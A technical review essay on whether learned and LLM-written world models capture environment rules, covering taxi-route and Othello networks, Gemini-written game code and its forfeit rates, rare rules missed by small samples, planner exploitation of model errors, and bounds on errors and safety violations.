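A network can also make few illegal moves because the test is easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

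They proposed two stricter tests for environments with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one street corner. The same continuations are legal after both histories, so a network that has learned the rules should accept the same continuations after each. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

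Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on a map with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. For all three, almost 100% of top choices were legal turns, but they scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 on compression, where 1 is perfect. The random-walk network did very well on distinction, while the other two recognized fewer than a quarter of the distinguishing continuations. The street map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions.

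Detours also made the networks produce fewer valid routes. Without detours, the shortest-route network produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when software replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to zero when it replaced half. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced. That 74% fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

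The two Othello networks of Li and colleagues differed in the same way. Both completed every game legally when none of the moves were replaced. When 10% of moves were replaced at random, the network trained on championship games completed 5% of its games legally, while the one trained on random games completed 97%. Both comparisons again mix the type of data with the amount. The taxi network trained on random walks saw about 30 times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes, and was also larger.

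### Losing one's place on a good map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi networks were far from having learned the street map. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) concluded that the random-walk network had learned an accurate map and sometimes failed to track its position on it. Inside the network, they found a representation of nearly every intersection, and for 99.4% of these representations they could read off exactly which turns were legal there.

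The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a fairly small part of its internal state, so their representations overlap. On most rides, the signal for the current intersection is strong enough to stand out. The signal weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in training, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at some other intersection. Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the interference from the position signal. This eliminated 63% to 90% of the probability of an illegal turn, depending on the type of failure.

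Their diagnosis also changes how to interpret the compression test. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network had located both routes correctly, and the errors came later, as the continuation led it into unfamiliar conditions.

The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides between distant points, and on 25.6% of rides when software forced unlikely detours on it. These figures may understate how often it mistakes its location. It represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal.

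Whether an accurate internal representation of the board leads to legal moves may depend on the game. When Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's representation, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which suggests that it uses the representation. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to report the position as well as predict moves. With enough data, the reports were almost perfect, but the networks made illegal moves about as often as those trained only to predict moves.

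Other researchers have changed the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a taxi network that also learns to predict its own next internal state. Its compression score of 0.71 was the best among the four training methods compared. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once also improves compression, and that a further change to the training makes the network more robust to detours. But its detour test replaced only 1% of turns, compared with up to 75% in the original test.

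## What happens when the rules are rebuilt as code from text and examples?

The networks in the previous section stored what they had learned as millions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. A code world model is an ordinary computer program. A language model writes it from a description of the environment and some recorded experience, and a planner then uses it to search, as AlphaZero does with its simulator.

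Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on ten two-player games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They compared a planner that used the game's true code, the same planner with code written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. For both writing code and playing, Gemini was given the rules in English and records of the same five games between random players. It was a leading model in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

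Players in the arena were never told which moves were legal. A player that tried an illegal move, crashed or ran out of time forfeited the game. Carter Wendelken, one of the researchers, said in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026) that the team had switched off retries. So unlike MuZero, the planner with rebuilt rules had no mask from the real game to block illegal moves.

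### How the program gets written and corrected

The program has to supply a fixed set of functions. One takes a state and a move and returns the next state. Others return the legal moves, the player whose turn it is, the rewards and what each player can see.

Software turns every step of the sample games into a unit test, a small automatic check of the program. If a recorded game of tic-tac-toe begins with X taking the centre, the test gives the program an empty board and that move, then compares its answers with the record. The records include the legal moves at each step, so the tests directly check whether the program identifies them correctly. The share of tests that a program passes is its transition accuracy.

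When a draft fails, the software sends Gemini a failed test with its error message and prompts it for a corrected version. This continues until every test passes or Gemini reaches its limit of 500 calls. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a later system for partly hidden games, returns up to 20 mismatches at a time but allows at most three rounds of repair.

Always revising the latest draft can lead to a dead end, so Lehrach's team kept a tree of drafts and chose which one to revise by Thompson sampling. For each draft, the search draws a random number from the distribution

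Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h)),

where h is the share of tests passed and C is 5, and it revises the draft with the highest number. (The paper prints the second term as 1 + (1 − C)·h, which would be negative for any draft that passes more than a quarter of its tests, so this is presumably what it means.) Between a draft that passes 80% of its tests and one that passes 40%, the search would pick the weaker one about 12% of the time. It also favours drafts that it has seldom revised.

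This worked very well for the five games in which both players see everything. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four took two calls each. Generalized chess, a new game with unfamiliar pieces on a five-by-five board, took about five, and backgammon took 17. The researchers then checked the programs on 10,000 transitions from new games. Four of the five programs made no errors, and the backgammon program made about seven in 10,000.

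A program that passes such a check may still be wrong in some positions, but a small enough game can be checked in full. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, compared a rebuilt tic-tac-toe program with the true rules in all 5,478 positions that can arise. The program matched the rules on everything a planner would query. Its only error was listing legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over.

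### Who forfeited

Each pair of players met 200 times, with the rebuilt-code planner moving first in half the games. The table shows forfeits per 100 games when the planner played Gemini. The first number in each pair of numbers is for games where the planner moved first. In the last five games listed, some information is hidden from the players.

| Game | Accuracy of rebuilt rules in new games | Gemini's forfeits | Rebuilt code's forfeits |
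|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 92, 97 | 0, 0 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Bargaining | 98% | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 16, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Hand of War | 98% | 16, 0 | 11, 39 |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 99, 100 | 1, 0 |

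Over all ten games, Gemini forfeited 31% of the time, compared with under 3% for the rebuilt code. Both were based on the same information about the rules, so the difference must come from how it was used. Gemini had to apply the rules afresh at every move when playing, but when programming it wrote them into code once and used tests to find its mistakes.

Nearly all of Gemini's forfeits came in chess, backgammon and gin rummy, the games with the most possible actions (5,555, 1,352 and 241). Some may be notation errors. Gemini forfeited all 200 of its backgammon games, perhaps because it wrote its moves in a form the arena doesn't accept, which would also count as a forfeit.

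Aguilar Martín found the same pattern on a much smaller scale with two small OpenAI models. When the models played directly, one made six illegal moves in 30 games of tic-tac-toe and the other made five. In Connect Four, they made zero and two, respectively. Planners using code the models had written made no illegal moves.

Hand of War, a card game the researchers invented, is the exception. The rebuilt code forfeited 50 of 200 games, while Gemini forfeited only 16. In games with hidden cards, the program also has to guess what the player can't see, and the researchers tried two ways of doing so. The version in the table reconstructs the whole sequence of deals and moves. Another version guesses the current state directly, and it forfeited none of its 200 games. Both versions had a transition accuracy of 98%, so accuracy doesn't explain the forfeits.

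### How a weak opponent hides errors

A game stops at the first forfeit, so the count for one player depends on the other. Suppose the rebuilt code has a chance p of forfeiting on each of its turns and its opponent a chance q. If the rebuilt code moves first and nothing else ends the game, it is the one to forfeit in a share of games equal to

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If a program has a 5% chance of forfeiting on each of its turns and its opponent has a 90% chance, the program forfeits under 6% of games. Against an opponent that never forfeits, the same program would forfeit 87% of games lasting 40 turns.

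Something similar happened in gin rummy, where players draw and discard cards to build sets and runs until one ends the hand by "knocking", which starts a scoring phase with several steps. After all 500 calls, the rebuilt rules were only about 75% accurate on new transitions (the paper's running text gives 79%). The planner using these rules looked nearly faultless against Gemini, which forfeited almost every game. But it forfeited 94% of its games in both seats against the true-code planner, which forfeited none.

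The gin rummy scores measure little besides forfeits. A player who forfeits evidently loses 123 points, because each average payoff that Lehrach and colleagues report for the game equals 123 times the difference between the two players' forfeit rates. Against Gemini, for example, the planner averaged 123 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 120.54 points when it moved first. Games without a forfeit therefore added nothing on average, and the planner's large winning margin over Gemini came entirely from Gemini's forfeits.

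An opponent that never forfeits can also keep errors from showing. The random player always picks a legal move, yet the rebuilt code forfeited only 4% and 13% of its gin rummy games against it. The researchers attribute the program's inaccuracy to the scoring phase, and a random player seldom collects a hand good enough to knock. Most of these games probably never reached the rules the program had wrong, whereas games against the true-code planner would have.

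This casts doubt on the zeros for chess and backgammon in the table, since Gemini cut most of those games short. The games against the random player remove some of that doubt. The rebuilt-code planner lost none of its 800 games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, generalized tic-tac-toe and generalized chess against that player, so it can't have forfeited any. It lost four of 200 backgammon games, so it forfeited at most four.

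The paper gives only wins and losses against the true-code planner for these five games. In generalized chess the planners were about even. The rebuilt code won 67 games and the true code won 60, which would be hard to achieve with frequent forfeits. In backgammon the rebuilt code lost 185 of 200 games. That result doesn't fit the paper's description of the two planners as similarly good in all five games, and the paper doesn't report whether illegal moves contributed to the losses.

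Gemini's own forfeit rate also depended on its opponent. When it moved first in generalized chess, it forfeited 97 of 100 games against the planner but 5 of 100 against a neural network that had practised inside the rebuilt game. It still lost 95 of the 100 games against the network. Perhaps it forfeited less often because the network usually won before Gemini made an illegal move. Because the forfeit rate varies with the opponent, neither figure measures how often Gemini breaks the rules per move.

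### When the hidden cards stay hidden

In the results so far, the sample games revealed everything afterwards, including each player's cards. Lehrach's team call this the open deck. They also tried a closed deck, where the sample games contained only what one player saw and did.

Without the true states, most of the unit tests are impossible. Instead, the program has to generate a complete history, including the deals and the opponent's moves, that would explain what the player saw. The software replays this history through the program and checks that it reproduces the player's observations and actions. It also plays random games inside the program to check that nothing crashes and that the games end.

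These tests are much weaker. Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, gives the example of a game that uses a four-sided die. A program that assumes a six-sided die is consistent with every possible roll, so a pass-or-fail test misses the error. The error affects only the probabilities. After ten rolls, the correct program gives the record a probability 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as high. More seriously for illegal moves, the closed-deck tests printed in the paper never compare the program's list of legal moves with the real one.

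The closed deck also required more calls. Quadranto, another invented game, needed 99 instead of 6, and Hand of War needed 338 instead of 144. Yet in four of the five games, the finished programs never forfeited against Gemini. In Hand of War they did better than the open-deck programs, and the researchers suggest this may be because they were free to use a simpler description of the game. The programs did badly at gin rummy. The table shows how often the rebuilt-code planner forfeited, again when moving first and then when moving second.

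| Opponent in gin rummy | Open deck | Closed deck |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1%, 0% | 38%, 76% |
| Random legal moves | 4%, 13% | 97%, 99% |
| Planner with the true code | 94%, 94% | 93%, 97% |

With the closed deck, the errors became visible even against a random opponent. As a safeguard, the system made up to ten attempts to reconstruct a possible state, and if they all failed, it played a random move that was legal under the program's rules. If the program was faulty, that move could still be illegal in the real game.

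The clean record in Hand of War may not be reliable either. In a separate experiment, the researchers built programs from 100 sample games instead of five and matched the planner against networks that had practised inside such programs. With the closed deck, the planner forfeited all 200 games of Hand of War. The paper doesn't explain why. Crashes and timeouts also count as forfeits, so illegal moves may not have been the cause.

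### How much the program learned from examples

Gemini rebuilt the code from written rules and sample games that listed the legal moves, so it did not learn purely from experience. Murphy presents the text and the games as two accounts of the same rules that can be used to check each other. Comparing the rebuilt code with the true code therefore tests how well a language model translates written rules into a program when it has examples to catch its mistakes.

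Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini write the rules of the generalized chess from the DeepMind study as code, using 40 sample games. With the rules text as well, its program passed all the tests in four runs out of five. Without the text, no program passed in five runs, and none passed for Trike, a little-known board game. For a variant of tic-tac-toe, two of five programs passed without the text, apparently because the model already knew the game.

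Aguilar Martín also left a single rule out of the text. That rule gives the win to the player with more pieces when a game of the generalized chess reaches 100 moves. Two sizes of GPT-5.4 wrote programs from the incomplete text and 40, 120 or 200 sample games, 20 times for each combination, and all 120 programs lacked the rule. With 200 games, the chance that the first batch contained no example of the rule was 0.6%. Showing the models 54 real examples of it didn't help, but when the text stated the rule, the smaller model coded it correctly at the first attempt. In the same study, a program could pass every test and still get important cases wrong.

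So neither main result applies directly to agents that learn only by trial. The perfect record in generalized chess depended on a written rulebook, and an agent without one would probably have done much worse. The failures in gin rummy occurred even with a rulebook, which suggests that a translator can fail on complicated rules even when the text is complete.

### Smaller models as rule writers

Writing such programs takes a capable model. Wendelken said that the programs got noticeably better with each step up in model size, from Google's small Gemma models to Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, tried to train the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to write a game in a single attempt, without the loop of tests and repairs.

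They first trained Qwen to imitate correct programs for 23 games, then rewarded it for programs that passed automatic checks. On seven other games, its overall score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But much of the overall score comes from checks that a program can pass without following its game's rules, such as whether it runs and whether the same move always has the same effect. On the checks of whether a program follows its game's rules, Qwen rose from 8.5% to 14.4%, while GPT-4o scored 33.8%.

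The gains were uneven. In generalized chess, the score for following the rules rose from 1.6% to 20.8%. In gin rummy, every trained version scored zero, as did GPT-4o. Some programs contained comments that reconstructing the hidden cards was too difficult, followed by placeholder code that just returned the last action.

These scores have two weaknesses. A language model wrote the rule checks, about five scenarios per game, and the researchers warn that the scenarios may be wrong. The researchers also didn't have the programs play any games, so nobody knows how often a planner using them would forfeit.

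Rebuilding less of the game may be a better way to make the job easier. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash write only a check for legal moves, and this check prevented every illegal move in 145 text games.

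## Why do learned rules fail in rare situations?

The rebuilt gin rummy program's errors were mainly in the scoring phase, which random players seldom reach. Learned rules often fail in rarely reached situations like this. An agent can't learn a rule from experience that never involves it, and a planner may steer toward situations its model gets wrong. Small errors can also grow when the model predicts many steps ahead.

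### Rules that never come up

Suppose a rule comes into play with probability r in each training episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance that N episodes contain no example of the rule is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

If a rule comes up in 2.5% of episodes, the chance that an agent has seen no examples of it is 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 36% after 40 episodes and 0.975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% after 200. For a rule that comes up in a fraction r of episodes, a 95% chance of seeing at least one example takes about 3/r episodes, which is roughly 120 here. A rule that comes up once in 10,000 episodes would take about 30,000.

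A better learning method doesn't solve this problem. As Aguilar Martín points out, a model with the rule and an otherwise identical model without it make the same predictions about every step in such a record. No score based on those predictions can rank the correct model higher. The agent would have to get the rule from somewhere else, such as a text or what it already knows about similar environments.

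Missing a rare rule in training may not matter much if the rule stays rare. If a rule comes up in a fraction r of episodes, both in training and afterwards, the chance that an agent never meets it in N training episodes and then meets it in the next one is r(1 − r)ᴺ. This chance is largest when r = 1/(N + 1), and for N = 40 it is at most about 0.9%. It stays small because agents usually meet common rules during training and seldom meet very rare ones afterwards.

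That reassurance no longer holds when the agent behaves differently from whoever produced its training data. An agent is more likely to miss a rule that rarely came up in the data, and missing it does more harm if the agent's own behaviour triggers the rule often. The chess network trained on Lichess games had this problem when an opponent steered it into unfamiliar positions.

### How planners find a model's mistakes

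Planning also changes which situations an agent meets. Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes, and its learned model is right about 999 of them. The remaining route goes down the staircase, but the model classifies the staircase as a ramp and predicts that this route is the fastest. A robot that picked routes at random would fall about once in 1,000 deliveries, while one that picks the fastest predicted route would go down the stairs every time.

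A second model accounts for the stairs but wrongly predicts delays on 200 clear routes. It is right about only 80% of routes, compared with 99.9% for the first model, yet its robot never falls. Average accuracy wrongly ranks the first model higher because it counts every route equally, while the planner chooses the route with the best predicted outcome.

Random errors have a similar effect. If all the routes are equally good and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking of ten routes is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. Searching more routes therefore makes the prediction for the chosen one less trustworthy.

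In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent discovered ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. When the researchers made the model almost deterministic, its monsters never fired. Agents trained in this version usually got a perfect score in the model but did worse than random play in the real game.

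In a ball-in-cup task in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The study concluded that how well a model fits its data is a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it. Lambert and colleagues (2020) called this problem "objective mismatch" because training improves a model's predictions, while what matters is the resulting behaviour. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues note that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, but may also do well with an inaccurate model by acting in ways that never expose its errors.

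*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true environment does or ranks them all equally. A model that treats only some unequal policies as equal must therefore also reverse the order of another pair. But the two reversed policies may differ only trivially in value, and a planner may never have to choose between them.

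In practice the effect is sometimes small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of swinging up a two-link pendulum and found little difference. The paper suggests this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

### Small errors over many steps

The length of the prediction matters because one mistake can affect everything after it. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how large the total error can get. Researchers first used it for rewards, and *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) extended it to safety costs. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the version for H steps is

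|C − Ĉ| ≤ εH + δH(H − 1)/2.

C is the expected total cost of a policy in the real environment, and Ĉ is the total the model predicts for the same policy from the same starting state. The largest error in the predicted cost of a single step is ε, and the largest error in the probability the model assigns to any set of next states is δ.

An error in predicting the cost of a step counts once, so the first term grows in proportion to H. An error in predicting where the agent goes can affect the cost of every later step, so the second term grows roughly with the square of H. If the model predicts costs perfectly (ε = 0) but has a transition error of δ = 0.01, the limit for 100 steps is 49.5.

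Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived a lower limit,

|C − Ĉ| ≤ H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ)/δ,

which gives 36.6 in this case. They also proved that no lower limit holds in general, using an example with two states. In a version of it with costs, a robot starts on a dry floor, where each step costs 0, and its model predicts that it will stay there. In reality, every step has a 1% chance of taking it onto a patch of oil that it can't leave, where each step costs 1. The chance that it is on the oil after t steps is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an expected cost of 36.6, although the model predicted zero. About 63% of episodes include at least one costly step.

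The total is so large because the robot never gets off the oil. If each slip lasted only one step, the same 1% error would add about one bad step per 100. The lemma describes the worst case, and errors do less damage when the agent can recover.

The lemma also requires δ to cover every state. A model that omits a rare rule may be completely wrong in the one state where the rule applies, which makes δ equal to 1 and the limit useless. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, instead average the errors over the states the policy visits in the real environment. For their 14-step predictions, with later steps counting slightly less, the limit becomes 13.1ε + 83.2δ when costs run from 0 to 1. If the average transition error is above 0.16, this limit is larger than any possible gap, and they couldn't show from their data that the error was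 below that.

In 17 of 18 training runs, the model predicted less cost than the agents incurred. The shortfall was about a third in both settings with reported figures, a simulated battle and a running robot. Random errors would have gone in both directions. Training policies inside the model would be expected to produce this optimistic bias, but the study doesn't establish that as the cause.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also works out how far ahead a planner can safely look. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and the designer accepts reversed rankings if the values differ by at most 1 in at least one of the two environments. A model with δ = 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, while a model a hundred times as accurate (δ = 0.0001) allows 101 steps, only about nine times as many.

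### The missing tiebreak

Aguilar Martín also measured how much a planner loses by lacking the 100-move tiebreak in generalized chess. The tiebreak awards a game that reaches 100 moves to the player with more pieces, and a program without it scores that game as a draw. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). Without it, 43% of a planner's games against itself reached the move limit, compared with 3% of random games.

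Lehrach and colleagues had accepted rebuilt programs if they reproduced every step of some sample games. To test this criterion, Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a text that left out the tiebreak rule, each with its own sample of random games. The tiebreak never came up in ten of the samples, and nine of the programs written from those passed despite lacking the rule. The other ten programs all failed, so the check detected the missing rule only when the sample included an example of it.

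To isolate the effect on play, Aguilar Martín then used a hand-written program that was correct except for the missing tiebreak. A planner using it scored 0.404 against a planner with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the score was 0.495. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.384 to 0.424 and 0.475 to 0.515) don't overlap. Across 20 sets of games, the difference averaged 0.091 and ranged from zero to 0.19.

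The nine approved programs written by GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.345, probably because they had other faults too. Programs written from the complete text scored 0.471.

The missing rule barely lowered measured accuracy. Programs without it were right about at least 98% of the states their planners visited. Positions at the move limit with unequal pieces determined who won, but they made up less than 1% of those states.

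Aguilar Martín combines the two factors in a formula for the expected harm:

expected harm = κ(1 − r)ᴺ,

where κ is the win rate a planner loses when its program lacks the rule, and (1 − r)ᴺ is the chance that the sample fails to reveal the omission. Changing the move limit changes how often random games reach the tiebreak. The table applies the formula to samples of 40 games, with κ fixed at 0.091.

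| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34% | about 0% | 0.000 |
| 60 | 11% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 0.033 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.058 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 0.070 |

With 200 sample games and a limit of 100 moves, the expected loss would fall to about 0.0006.

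The harm increases as the rule becomes rarer in random games, because planners keep reaching the limit. In a separate measurement, raising the limit from 30 to 100 moves cut the share of random games that reached it from 44% to 7%. The share of planner games that reached it was 18% at 30 moves and 28% at 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula depends on this pattern, and κ would have to fall if the limit were so high that planners rarely reached it either.

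The formula also assumes that whoever writes the program will include a rule once the sample contains an example of it, but the language models didn't.

### Why more examples did not restore the rule

None of the 120 programs described earlier contained the tiebreak, but faults in the software kept most of the evidence from the two GPT-5.4 models that wrote them. The prompt contained only the first 30 recorded steps, which can't include move 100, and the error messages left out the correct results. Aguilar Martín found these faults, corrected the error messages and had the models write 12 more programs with 200 games each. None of the 12 included the tiebreak, although nine of them got almost everything else right.

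Other ways of supplying examples also failed. Three rounds of games played with the faulty program produced 11 examples of the tiebreak. With the 54 real examples, the smaller model's program scored 0.35 against the true rules, up from 0.28 without them, and the larger model's scored 0.42. With 120 artificial positions that could never arise in a game, the larger model's program broke down almost completely. When the text stated the rule, the smaller model's program scored 0.53, about even with its opponent. These scores are rough because each comes from one program and about 40 games. The stronger evidence is that none of the programs written from the incomplete text contained the rule.

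The models may have given the written specification more weight than the examples. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet identified the games that didn't fit but kept its rule that they were draws because the rule matched the specification. If the incomplete specification implied a draw, the examples contradicted it instead of filling a gap. The experiment would then test which source the models favored as well as whether they could infer a rule.

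*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) avoids this conflict by removing the text. Programs that language models wrote from recorded transitions alone were right on at most 43% of test cases, compared with 100% for a program written from the rules without any transitions. The test cases covered every branch of the rules, so failures on rare branches affected the score. One program reproduced about 90% of the transitions its model had been shown but got only a third of the test cases right. The models were fairly small, with 20 to 30 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

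### Where the gap did not appear

Aguilar Martín first looked for the problem in games with complete rules and didn't find it. Two small OpenAI models wrote 30 programs for generalized tic-tac-toe, the original generalized chess and Trike. Of these, 23 reproduced their sample games perfectly, and their accuracy dropped by at most 0.8 percentage points on the positions a planner visits. The other seven didn't reproduce their sample games, so this check would have ruled them out before use. For small games with a complete rulebook, 40 random games were evidently enough to reveal a bad program.

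Rules that were both rare and important were also hard to find. Of five extra rules tried in Connect Four, the three that strongly affected play each came up in at least 12% of random games, so a sample of 40 games would miss any one of them at most 0.6% of the time. The other two were rarer but had little or no effect. Aguilar Martín chose the chess tiebreak because it was both rare and important. The experiment shows that a program can pass a test that requires a perfect score and still lose, but not how often this happens in ordinary games.

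The evidence for the finding about examples also comes mostly from GPT-5.4, with three more programs from a Qwen model and two from Claude Sonnet. Newer models now outperform all of these, and Aguilar Martín leaves open whether a stronger model could infer the missing rule.

Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon to show how extreme the mismatch between random and competent play can get. Each player must make eight safe moves in a row to reach the final round. Competent players always get there, while two random players do so about once in 65,000 games. A program whose only error was in the final round passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 of its games against a correct program. Replacing one of the random games with a game between competent players exposed the error. But producing that game required a planner with the true rules, and an agent that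 learns by trial doesn't have those rules.

### From lost games to broken rules

The chess experiment measured lost games, not illegal moves. The tiebreak determines who wins, so a planner that lacks it can lose without making an illegal move. The coverage formula applies equally to a rule about locked doors or staircases, because it depends only on whether the training data contain an example. The loss of 0.091, however, applies only to this game and planner. Not knowing about the stairs would harm the delivery robot far more than not knowing about a locked door.

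Omitting the tiebreak also misleads a planner differently from omitting a danger. A program without the tiebreak overrates positions where its player has fewer pieces at the move limit and underrates positions where its player has more. A model that omits a danger only overrates the dangerous positions, which could lead a planner to the danger more often than this experiment suggests, particularly if the dangerous route is also the shortest. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a planner may report no violations in its model and still be unsafe because the model leaves out the relevant event.

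*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this failure with a simulated car. The car's model learned from 1,500 drives on a normal surface. The researchers then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Safety software was supposed to take over the steering before a collision, but it relied on the learned model, and the car hit an obstacle.

One of the systems tested looks for disagreement among several predictors, a signal that methods for penalizing model uncertainty often use. The disagreement stayed low even in the slippery zone, presumably because all the predictors had learned from the same drives. The difference between the model's predictions and what the car then observed did reveal the problem, but it rose only once the car had entered the zone.

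## Must an agent break a rule in order to learn it?

Cao and Bansal's car found the slippery zone only by driving into it. There is a simple argument that agents must learn every rule this way, by breaking it. If an agent has ten actions, three of them forbidden, and can't tell which until it tries them, it will commit three violations by trying all ten, while an agent that knows the rule from the start will commit none.

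The argument assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one action from the result of another, that trying an action is the only way to find out about it, that a single try is conclusive, and that the agent survives its mistakes. It also assumes that the agent has a reason to try everything. An agent that needs only one permitted action, and tries actions in random order, commits 3/(7 + 1) ≈ 0.4 violations on average before it finds one. To be sure of finding the best permitted action, it would have to try the rest, since any untried action might be better.

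If a single violation destroys the agent, its chance of trying all seven permitted actions first is 1 in 120. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more general result about agents that are certain to behave optimally in the long run in any environment. Unless the environment can guarantee near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent must keep trying everything, so it eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if every mistake can be repaired. It proposes giving the agent a supervisor to ask, so that it can learn about an action without trying it.

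### Rules that take many violations to learn

When feedback is noisy, an agent may need more than one try to learn that an action breaks a rule. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments where an action's cost varies between tries, and an action is unsafe if its average cost exceeds a limit. The number of tries needed to recognize an unsafe action is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the excess over the limit. An excess of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 tries, and an excess of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000.

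An action can also be unsafe because it sometimes leads to a dead end, a state with no safe way out. If that happens on 1% of tries, an agent needs about 100 times as many tries to recognize that the action is unsafe as it needs to recognize the dead end.

For a family of simple tree-shaped environments, Zuo and colleagues prove that no reliable method can establish that an action is unsafe with substantially fewer tries. This is about the closest the theory comes to proving that an agent must break a rule to learn it. But the proof covers only agents that want to establish this and have no other source of information. An agent willing to avoid the action without knowing whether it is unsafe doesn't need to try it.

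### How violations add up

Most of the theory uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which a policy π should keep its expected cost per episode, C(π), within a limit d. The agent starts without knowing the transitions, rewards or costs, and follows policies π₁ to π_K over K episodes. Its cumulative violation is

V₊(K) = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d).

A weaker measure lets cautious episodes make up for unsafe ones:

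V(K) = max(0, Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)).

If a robot's expected cost alternates between 0.2 above the limit and 0.2 below it, then after 1,000 episodes V₊ is 100 and V is zero.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, assume only that some policy satisfies the constraints, not that the agent knows one. Before each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP considers every environment consistent with its data and plans for the most favourable. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, V₊(K) is then at most about

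H²√(S³AK),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraints, has the same bound. For two algorithms that need less computation, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weaker measure.

Under this bound, four times as many episodes can produce twice the total violation, so the average per episode falls. The square root arises because small excesses are hard to detect. Ruling out an action with an excess of Δ takes about 1/Δ² tries, for a total excess of Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. The worst case is an excess of about 1/√K, which is just too small to detect within K episodes and adds up to about √K.

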